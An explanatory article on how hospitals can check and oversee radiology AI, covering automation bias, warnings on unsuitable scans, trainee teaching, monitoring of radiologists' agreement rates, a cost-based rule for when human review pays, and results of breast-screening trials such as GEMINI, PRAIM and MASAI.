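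An explanation may also reveal one type of error but not another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, doctors used several kinds of explanation to check software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them verify individual lesions but not how the software had combined the lesions into an overall stage.

Many studies test only whether explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of its seven imaging studies. More trust helps when the software is right, but it makes errors harder to catch. A fall in trust like the one Ewals found could be an improvement if clinicians had trusted the software too much.

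### Warning when an image is outside the valid range

An overall accuracy figure is poor guidance for radiologists because AI errors cluster in certain kinds of scan. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists need to know, for example, that a tool will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. Her figure is illustrative, not a measurement of a particular product. If such a tool were right on 95% of all scans and one patient in ten moved, scans of those patients would account for 60% of its errors.

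| | Scans | AI errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient moved | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Patient kept still | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| All scans | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A radiologist who knew only the 95% figure would trust the software too much on blurred scans and too little on sharp ones. Taking extra care with the blurred scans would focus attention on the tenth of the work that contains 60% of the errors.

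Software could give this warning itself. Before analysing a scan, it could check for blurring, an unsuitable view or a scanner it had not been tested on, then display a warning or withhold the result. In the example, withholding the result for every blurred scan would remove 30 errors but also 70 correct readings. If the software withheld a result, the radiologist's screen would have to show clearly that the software had not assessed the scan.

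Withholding an AI result may be safer than showing it with a warning that radiologists can ignore. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Doctors also grow used to alerts. Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors override about half of the warnings in electronic medical records, such as those about drug interactions.

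These checks work only for problems that developers thought to look for. They could miss a subtle change, such as the scanner upgrade that raised one mammography system's recall rate. A hospital would notice a change like that sooner from the jump in the number of mammograms flagged.

### Teaching known failure conditions

Kottler would also train radiologists on when each tool tends to fail, although she doubts that anyone can remember the details of many systems. Ewals and colleagues gave all 20 of their radiologists a tutorial with example scans that included false positives and missed nodules. Half also answered questions about the software and received feedback. Both versions improved the radiologists' understanding of the software, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments after seeing its advice. Because everyone had a tutorial, the study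 did not test whether training was better than no training.

The French double-reading experiment is more encouraging. Readers who had received a summary of the AI's typical mistakes corrected more first readings when they knew who had made each one.

A general reminder to be careful may have less effect, because it can make readers doubt a diagnosis without leading them to look again and find the error. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, radiographers used a checklist when reading bone X-rays with AI. Their certainty in their diagnoses fell by 20–40%, but only three participants changed a diagnosis.

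Few doctors have had much AI training of any kind. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 27% of US doctors had received no training from any source, and 92% wanted more. Of the 73% with some training, 11% had received a lot from at least one source, or about 8% of all doctors. Knowable Magazine's account of the survey gives the impression that the 11% refers to all doctors. The survey covered all specialties, and radiologists may have had more training because they use more AI.

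Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, proposes that hospitals collect their AI tools' mistakes for teaching. Trainees would review scans that the software had flagged for bleeding, decide whether they agreed and explain why. She argues for adding such sessions to residency programmes but does not report how many already have them. Pesapane also recommends teaching from disagreements between radiologists and AI, starting early in a radiologist's career.

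Teaching cases chosen only from disagreements between radiologists and the software would leave out the AI errors that radiologists accepted. A teaching collection therefore also needs cases in which a biopsy or later scan proved both wrong. It should include correct AI readings too, because trainees who see only the software's mistakes may learn to reject everything it marks.

### Monitoring how often radiologists agree with AI

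Hospitals can also look for radiologists who trust the software too much or too little. Kottler would talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 readings from a tool that is right on 95. Five of those readings are wrong and the radiologist overruled only one, so they accepted at least four errors, or all five if the reading they overruled was right.

An agreement rate of 95% would look normal even if the radiologist had overruled the wrong cases. The table is simplified to yes/no readings, so overruling a wrong reading always gives the right answer.

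| AI readings accepted, out of 100 | Fewest possible final errors | Most possible final errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 6 |
| 95 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | 5 | 15 |

Suppose AI software makes five errors in 100 readings, and a radiologist accepts 95 of the readings. The radiologist could have corrected all five errors, or could have accepted them all and overruled five correct readings, leaving ten errors instead of five.

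The number of AI errors also varies by chance. If a tool is right 95% of the time on average, about one in 27 batches of 100 readings will contain no more than one error, and a radiologist who accepted 99 readings in such a batch might have made no mistakes. The hospital needs a larger sample, and it should compare radiologists who read similar scans, because someone who reads mostly blurred scans should disagree with the software more often.

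An overall agreement rate can also obscure how differently radiologists respond to the software's positive and negative results. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists agreed with 97.2% of the software's negative results for lung clots but only 84.1% of its positive ones. If 10% of results were positive, the overall agreement rate would be 95.9%. A radiologist who accepted every negative result but only 59% of the positive ones would have the same overall rate, but might miss many clots the software had correctly flagged.

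A hospital that calculates the two rates separately will have less data for each. A quarter of the radiologists in the study had received 31 or fewer alerts. With 31 alerts, an agreement rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell a cautious radiologist from a careless one.

To find out whether radiologists overruled the right AI readings, a hospital has to compare a sample of accepted and overruled readings with biopsies, follow-up or an independent expert opinion. This comparison would be more informative with the interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, which records the radiologist's diagnosis before and after the AI output appears. The hospital could then distinguish a radiologist who missed a tumour unaided from one who saw it but changed their mind after seeing the AI output.

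### Whether regular AI use weakens unaided reading

Radiologists can catch AI errors only if they can still read scans well themselves. The best-known evidence that AI use weakens a doctor's own skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it, in the only study Sánchez found that measured such a loss directly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over that period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. The result also may not apply to radiology, because guiding a camera through the bowel is a different skill from reading a still image.

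Radiology has much less evidence. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight trainee radiologists to score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The trainees worked without AI, with AI available on request, and with AI built into the display. The study can show how each arrangement affects trainees' scores, but not how years of AI use affect their unaided reading. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, but recommends that training courses keep requiring competence without AI.

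In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause medical students and residents to lose skills, while 28% had the same concern about their own skills. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never develop those skills, a possibility the colonoscopy study did not test.

Reading each scan before seeing the AI output would give radiologists regular practice, though nobody has shown how much they need. A department could measure any decline in skill by having its radiologists read a new set of scans without AI each year. The sets would have to be equally difficult. A comparison group that rarely uses AI would help separate the effect of the software from the effects of age and workload.

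## Working out how much review an AI reading needs

Reviewing AI readings takes radiologists' time, corrects some errors and occasionally turns a correct reading into a wrong one. A hospital can weigh these effects with a short calculation if it knows how often the AI is wrong on a particular group of scans, how often reviewers correct those errors, and how often they change correct readings to wrong ones.

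### The review rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- e is the AI's error rate in the group of scans.
- c is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects.
- w is the share of the AI's correct readings that the reviewer spoils.
- k is the cost of one review as a fraction of the harm of one error. If k is 0.01, 100 reviews cost as much as one error.

If the harm of one error is the unit, the average harm per scan without review is e. With review, it is the errors the reviewer fails to correct, e(1 − c), plus the correct readings the reviewer spoils, (1 − e)w, plus the cost of the review, k. Review pays when

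e > e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w + k,

which simplifies to

e > (w + k) ÷ (c + w).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that c = 0.5, w = 0.005 and k = 0.01. Review is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong on more than 0.015 ÷ 0.505, or about 3%, of scans. Because most readings are correct, a small change in w has a large effect on this cut-off. If the reviewer changed one correct reading in 50 to a wrong one, instead of one in 200, the cut-off would rise to about 6%.

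*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a more general version for software that reads bank statements and invoices. Review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. The proof doesn't depend on what the software reads, so it also applies to medical scans.

### Reviewing some groups and not others

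How scans are grouped affects how many need review. A tool like the one in Nina Kottler's example is wrong on 5% of scans overall, but on 30% of the tenth in which the patient moved and 2.2% of the rest. If scans are reviewed when the error rate is above 3%, using the overall rate means reviewing all of them, while using each group's rate means reviewing only those in which the patient moved. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 scans.

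| | AI errors left | Errors reviewers add | Cost of review, in errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Review every scan | 25 | 4.8 | 10 | 39.8 |
| Review only scans with movement | 35 | 0.4 | 1 | 36.4 |

Reviewing every scan leaves the fewest wrong readings, about 30 compared with 35. It ranks second because the 900 extra reviews count as much as nine errors but prevent fewer than six. If k fell below about 0.006, reviewing every scan would be the better choice.

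### When reviewers catch few errors

If automation bias cuts c, the share of errors that reviewers correct, to 0.2, the cut-off error rate for review rises to about 7%. Reviewing every scan would then correct 10 of the 50 errors, add nearly five new ones and cost the equivalent of another 10. The hospital would do better to review only the scans with movement, though the total harm would still be 45.4, compared with 36.4 with good reviewers.

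A low c is therefore a reason to stop a review that achieves little, but it doesn't suggest that the AI is safe. It strengthens the case for better review or a safer tool. In this example, raising c back to 0.5 would remove harm equal to nine errors per 1,000 scans, while halving the AI's error rate in both groups would remove harm equal to 22.

Hospitals seldom know c and w, and both can change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* reports that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the software's positive results for lung clots, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half and others almost none. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, neither they nor the software found a clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses may have replaced a correct AI reading with a wrong one, but treatment could also have dissolved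 a real clot, so w can't be calculated from this figure.

### What a review costs

Reviewing an AI reading delays every patient waiting behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, finds that the cut-off for review rises when the reviewer's queue is long, and falls when errors are more harmful or review is more effective. A scan worth checking on a quiet morning might not be worth checking during a busy night shift. Each review also lengthens the queue, so the next review delays more patients.

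A reviewer can also check part of a reading. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts. Each line it looked up counted as 3 minutes, and each error it let through counted as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every line took 27 minutes by this count and caught every planted error, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) were wrong. This is the review rule with a perfect reviewer (c = 1, w = 0).

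A single lookup caught eight of the 25 errors (32%). At that rate, one lookup is worth doing once 1.6% of drafts are wrong, and checking every line is better only above about 6%. The equivalent for a radiologist is a glance at the place the software marked, which can rule out a false alarm with little effort, but finding something the software missed still takes a full search.

### When misses do more harm than false alarms

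The basic rule treats all errors as equally harmful. A hospital that considers misses worse can apply it separately to flagged and unflagged scans. Let h be the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a miss, and let k now be the cost of a review as a fraction of the harm of a miss. Review of unflagged scans pays when

share of unflagged scans with disease > (wh + k) ÷ (c + wh),

and review of flagged scans pays when

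share of flags that are false > (w + k) ÷ (ch + w).

The values of c and w can differ between the two groups, but for simplicity the next table keeps c = 0.5 and w = 0.005 for both. With two more invented values, h = 0.05 and k = 0.001, one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms or 1,000 reviews. The software is the one from the earlier example, which had 10,000 patients, 1% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

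| | Scans | AI error rate | Cut-off | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 92% | 20% | Yes |
| Not flagged | 8,920 | 0.11% | 0.25% | No |

The software is wrong on 10% of all scans, but nearly all of those errors are false alarms, and a radiologist who reviews only the flagged scans will see all the false alarms. Reviewing the unflagged scans too would be worthwhile only if the harm from one missed case outweighed the cost of about 3,200 reviews. Hospitals and patients may reasonably disagree about whether it does, and that disagreement can't be resolved with the formula.

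### Why beating the average radiologist is not enough

Software that makes fewer errors than the average radiologist may still need review, because the radiologist can catch some of its errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 4% of scans and the average radiologist, reading alone, is wrong on 5%. If that radiologist reviews the software's readings with c = 0.5 and w = 0.005, the final error rate is about 2.5%, lower than either alone. Software that is worse than the average radiologist overall may still need no review on its easiest scans.

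The average radiologist is also the wrong comparison when more than one person reads each scan. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, conclude that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems used in Australia, Sweden and the UK.

Doctors may also know things that the software does not. *The importance of multi-modal imaging and clinical information*, an international study of breast masses, found that software can classify images better than people, but not better than doctors who also have other scans and the patient's history. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, a small study of one product at one hospital, suggests that radiologists consider confirming a negative AI reading if the woman has symptoms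 or earlier mammograms. A hospital could apply this rule by using the request form and the archive to identify women in either group.

### How many cases show that an error rate is low

A hospital that wants to stop reviewing a group of scans has to show that errors there are rare. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, with an upper 95% limit of about 3 ÷ n. This limit is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors in n cases, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. The approximation works for n above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and credited it to Hanley.

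After 100 scans without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%, the cut-off in the first example. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 scans without an error. If one error turns up, it needs about 4,700 scans in total.

The number of cases needed also depends on the type of case. To show that software misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, a screening programme would need 3,000 women with cancer. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, it would have to screen 375,000. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the women the software clears has cancer, the programme needs only 3,000 cleared women and enough follow-up. That is a much weaker claim, since only eight in 1,000 would have cancer even if the software cleared everyone.

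Each group needs its own 3,000 cases. To be 95% sure about 10 groups at once, a hospital would need about 5,300 cases in each, using a standard correction for making several claims. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that similar cases, such as invoices from one supplier, carry less information than independent ones. The same is true of repeat scans of one patient.

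The upper limit is a cautious bound, not a best estimate, so using it as e in the review rule can lead to the wrong decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that such caution may be counterproductive, and that people should use everything they already know about the likely rate. After 60 scans with no errors, the upper limit is 5%, so a cut-off of 3% would call for review. Two standard estimates that assume no prior knowledge are 1.6% and 0.8%, both below the cut-off. Good results from similar hospitals could lower the estimate further. A sensible compromise is to use the best estimate to compare costs, and the upper limit to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to stop human review altogether.

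### Letting software pass on uncertain cases

A group can be as narrow as all the scans with the same AI score. If a hospital knows the error rate at each score, it can accept the readings whose error rate is below the cut-off and send the rest to a radiologist. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, trace this approach to Chow's "reject option", in which software declines to answer when it is too likely to be wrong. With a perfect reviewer, the review rule works the same way and passes a case on when e exceeds k.

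Their own experiment shows how badly this can fail when the score is a vision-language model's stated confidence. Eight models examined single slices of brain MRI scans for tumours or other gross abnormalities. On slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, one model could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and the others for at most 2.5%. The best model, Gemma-4-12B, stated an average confidence of 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it wrongly reported one. These were fairly small, downloadable models, so larger ones may do better.

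Newer methods, called learning to defer, also learn where people make mistakes. CoDoC, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, learns when to rely on an AI reading and when to rely on clinicians. In one hypothetical scenario based on past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the approach on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. A separate program chose who should decide whether each type of abnormality was present.

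| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI output | 92.3% |
| Program chooses AI or radiologists alone | 92.0% |
| Program chooses any of the three | 97.5% |

The last arrangement sent 38% of decisions to radiologists. It did equally well when the program's only input was the abnormality in question, so the program may mainly have learned which reader was best for each abnormality. The researchers also merged several radiologists' answers into one, which hides the differences between individuals. Two larger tests gave similar results, but the researchers simulated the AI's readings and its effect on radiologists.

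### Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

Under the review rule, a radiologist always starts from the AI reading, but a hospital could instead give some scans to a radiologist without it. Suppose that, for scans with movement, a radiologist working without the AI reading is wrong 8% of the time, and each full reading adds harm equal to 0.015 of an error. The average harm is then 0.095 per scan, compared with about 0.16 if the radiologist reviews the AI reading with c = 0.5. The hospital should therefore hide the AI output for those scans.

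Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment on chest X-rays, in which the best arrangement rarely gave a case to a radiologist with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more generally for separating the roles of AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). One of their proposals, described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, gives some scans to AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both, depending on how complex and clear the scans are. They expect separate roles to reduce automation bias and make radiologists less likely to ignore good advice from AI.

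Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Medical Brief, so he has a commercial interest. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he says "We're not there yet" and suggests that independent bodies may need to certify such systems.

The most detailed test of dividing cases comes from outside medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true. The AI model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each one was true.

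| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain ones added almost nothing. The researchers estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of statements worth giving to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit over using AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The participants were not experts, so these numbers do not apply to radiologists. But the best division of work depends on the AI version, so a hospital would have to recalculate it after an upgrade.

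Letting AI sort mammograms into low and high risk may also save money. In a model of breast screening costs, summarised in Applied Radiology's *AI Integration in Breast Cancer Screening Could Reduce Costs* (2025), this cut costs by 17.5–31.1% compared with using radiologists alone.

### Where the rule can mislead

A hospital may not know e for its own patients. In the brain MRI experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on fewer than 20% of slices from healthy volunteers, but it detected only 4% of the abnormal slices from patients. A hospital that chose it for its results on healthy people would have picked one of the models that miss the most disease. A scanner upgrade can make even a good local estimate outdated. Once radiologists stop reviewing a group, the hospital can no longer measure the AI's error rate in that group unless they keep reading a random sample.

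The value of c also varies. In the fact-checking experiment, people put in about 10% less effort, by several measures, when they could see the AI's probability, and the drop was largest when the AI was confident. Radiologists may also search less carefully as AI errors become rarer, so a value of c measured on a test set with many errors will probably be too high.

Rare, severe errors can make review necessary, yet a test may not include any. Suppose one AI error in 50 does 200 times the usual harm. The average error is then about five times as harmful as an ordinary one, and the cut-off in the first example falls from 3% to 0.6%. The scans without movement, with an error rate of 2.2%, would now need review. But only one in 2,250 of them would have a severe error, so a test of 1,000 scans would probably include none. For this reason, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial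 Document Recognition* sets a separate limit for each critical type of error. If the upper limit for any of them is too high, people keep checking the output, even if the average result is good.

Errors that the AI and the radiologist both miss make reviewed readings look safer than they are, though they do not change whether review is worthwhile. In the Northwell aneurysm study, radiologists found all 30 aneurysms the software was known to have missed, which suggests a c of 100%. If both had missed another 15, c would be 67%. The radiologists would still have corrected the same 30 errors, but 15 patients would have an unreported aneurysm.

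## What happened when AI changed the amount of human reading

Several hospitals and screening programmes have tested how much human reading they need once AI is available. Their results replace some of the invented values in the review rule with counts of real patients. Most of these results come from breast screening, where double reading lets a programme drop one human reading and keep the other.

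The table lists the arrangements from most to least human reading.

| Arrangement | Human readings of each mammogram | Who can catch a cancer that one human reader misses | Who can catch a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks what two readers have cleared | Two, plus a review of each AI flag | The other reader, or a reviewer who accepts the AI flag | Either reader |
| AI replaces the second reader | One, plus arbitration | An arbitrator who accepts the AI flag | The remaining reader |
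| AI chooses between one reader and two | One for most women, two for high scores | The same reader, if an AI mark changes their mind, or a second reader if the score is high | The single reader |
| AI clears low scores alone | None for low scores, two for the rest | The other reader, if the score is not low | Nobody, if the score is low |

In every arrangement, a cancer that all the human readers and the AI miss goes undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan.

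### AI as a check on finished reports

If AI runs only after the radiologist has reported, a wrong AI reading cannot influence that report, and an AI miss leaves the patient no worse off than without AI. False alarms still take up reviewers' time, and a reviewer who accepts one may send a healthy patient for more tests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested such a check on 10,333 patients who had CT scans of the liver with injected dye. According to the trial's registration, China Medical University's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a radiologist read each scan without AI while the software analysed it separately, and a senior radiologist or expert panel settled any disagreement.

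The check revealed 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, or about one malignant lesion for every 690 patients. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and doctors from several specialties met to discuss 22 cases. Treatment or follow-up changed for some patients, but the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anyone lived longer as a result or whether a second radiologist would have found the same lesions. Senior readers reviewed only disagreements between the AI and the radiologists, so the count excludes any lesions that both missed.

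Two further trials are under way or planned. Shengjing Hospital's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* will randomly assign patients to AI-assisted or standard reading and compare how many malignant lesions each misses. It has not started recruiting. TrialX's *LEAF (Liver Tumor dEtection And classiFication AI)* describes a study of about 2,500 patients at a large Chinese hospital, due to start in July 2026. The study's software looks for missed liver cancers on CT scans taken without injected dye.

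GEMINI, a study in the Aberdeen area of Scotland, added the same kind of check to routine breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI output. If the software, Mia, flagged a woman they had decided not to recall, two or three senior readers looked again at her mammograms with the suspicious areas outlined.

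| | Women |
|---|---|
| Cancer found by routine reading | 106 |
| Flagged by AI after routine reading had cleared them | 1,345 |
| Recalled by the senior readers | 55 |
| Cancer found after that recall | 11 |

The senior readers reviewed 122 flags for each extra cancer found, but 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. If every review took the longest time in its recorded range, the panel spent about 18 hours in total. With three readers present, that is at most five hours of readers' time per extra cancer. The panel's recalls were false alarms about as often as those in routine screening, since 20% of the women it recalled had cancer, compared with 21.9% in routine screening.

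Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration in the routine reading, so at least one reader had wanted to recall each of those women. Colleagues had decided against recall, and the AI flag reopened that decision.

The main reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of cases, was that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. Mia does not take earlier mammograms into account. Some of these dismissals may have been wrong. Arbitrators in the London study by Warren and colleagues overruled correct flags on many women with cancer, and GEMINI does not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count wrong dismissals.

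GEMINI also showed why a full human reading is a useful backup. A coding error stopped the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and Mia could not process another 1,260 examinations. Only about 64% of otherwise eligible women received an AI reading. The others had normal screening.

### An alert after each radiologist's own reading

PRAIM, a study in Germany's screening programme, also kept two radiologists but ran the AI check right after each gave an opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert and marked the area, but only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious.

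Radiologists saw this alert on 2,233 examinations and changed their minds on 1,077. After discussion with colleagues, they recalled 541 of these women and found cancer in 204, or 38%, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but the other radiologist read independently and might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the alert on the remaining 1,156 examinations, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

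The comparison with standard reading is less certain because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The group read without AI therefore contained a disproportionately high share of suspicious mammograms.

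The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated how likely radiologists were to use AI for each examination, based on the AI tag and which radiologists were reading. They gave the most weight to examinations where radiologists were about as likely to use AI as not.

| | AI group | Standard reading | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | |
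| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

With AI, the recall rate was higher before the adjustment and slightly lower after it, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right. The team tested the adjustment by repeating the analysis with an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval was wide, from −9.9% to +11.6%.

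More than half of the increase in cancers was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. The DCIS rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Some DCIS would later become invasive, but some would never cause harm, and finding those harmless cases exposes women to treatment they do not need. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara's manufacturer, plan two to three years of follow-up to see whether fewer cancers appear between screens.

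### AI in place of a second reader

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women, about 55,000 of them according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists.

The gain was much smaller than the 17.7% that Kelly and colleagues calculated when they simulated replacing the second reader in UK screening. The two studies tested different products on different women, but one would also expect a smaller gain when human reviewers can dismiss correct AI flags.

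GEMINI simulated a more cautious way to replace the second reader with AI. The AI's opinion counted as the second reading only if the AI and the first reader both cleared the woman. Otherwise, a second person read the mammograms as usual. The table compares this and two other simulated arrangements with routine double reading. The software's threshold differed between the simulated arrangements.

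| Simulated arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is second reader if both clear the woman | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The same, plus the AI check after routine reading | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| AI is second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader, including on recall | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The team had chosen the arrangement in the second row as its main one in advance. Its 31% saving assumes that one senior reader reviews each extra AI flag, but two or three did in the live study. The saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. The 31% figure also applies only to women whose images the software can process. If the software cannot read one examination in ten, as in GEMINI, the saving across all women is about 28%.

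In the first row, the arrangement lost none of the 106 cancers that routine reading had found, but with so few cancers, the true loss could be almost 3%. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would work in the same way after learning that no colleague would look at most of the mammograms. That reader might instead search more carefully or rely on the AI to catch anything they missed.

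### AI choosing between one reader and two

The best evidence on reducing human reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI, and researchers excluded 19 from the analysis. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that one radiologist read those that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

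Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers for up to two years if a woman had no further screen due.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
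| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or locally advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of generally more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial does not show that AI caused a reduction, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than a set amount worse than the old one. The researchers had set that margin at 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of the interval, 18% more, was within the margin.

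A 20% increase would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The result makes a larger increase unlikely, and health services have to judge whether the risk of an increase up to that size is acceptable in return for much less human reading.

The 12% reduction could be due to chance, although AusDoc's headline presents it as established. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. The lower numbers of invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but each of those differences could also be due to chance, and many of the same cancers appear in all three rows.

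The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. With interval cancers counted as misses, the published rates imply approximately these numbers:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. The two groups were probably similar at the start, so without AI, many of the other 65 or so cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen or never. Earlier detection may help a woman, but not if the cancer would never have caused symptoms.

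An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), reported an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women. Screen reading fell by 44.3%, according to de Vries and colleagues' summary. For it to fall that much, a single radiologist must have read nearly nine in ten mammograms. If the AI scored a cancer too low in one of those mammograms, only one radiologist had a chance to find it, instead of two. Radiologists still found more cancers overall, so the AI's help appears to have more than made up for the lost second reading. The trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of choosing which women got two readers.

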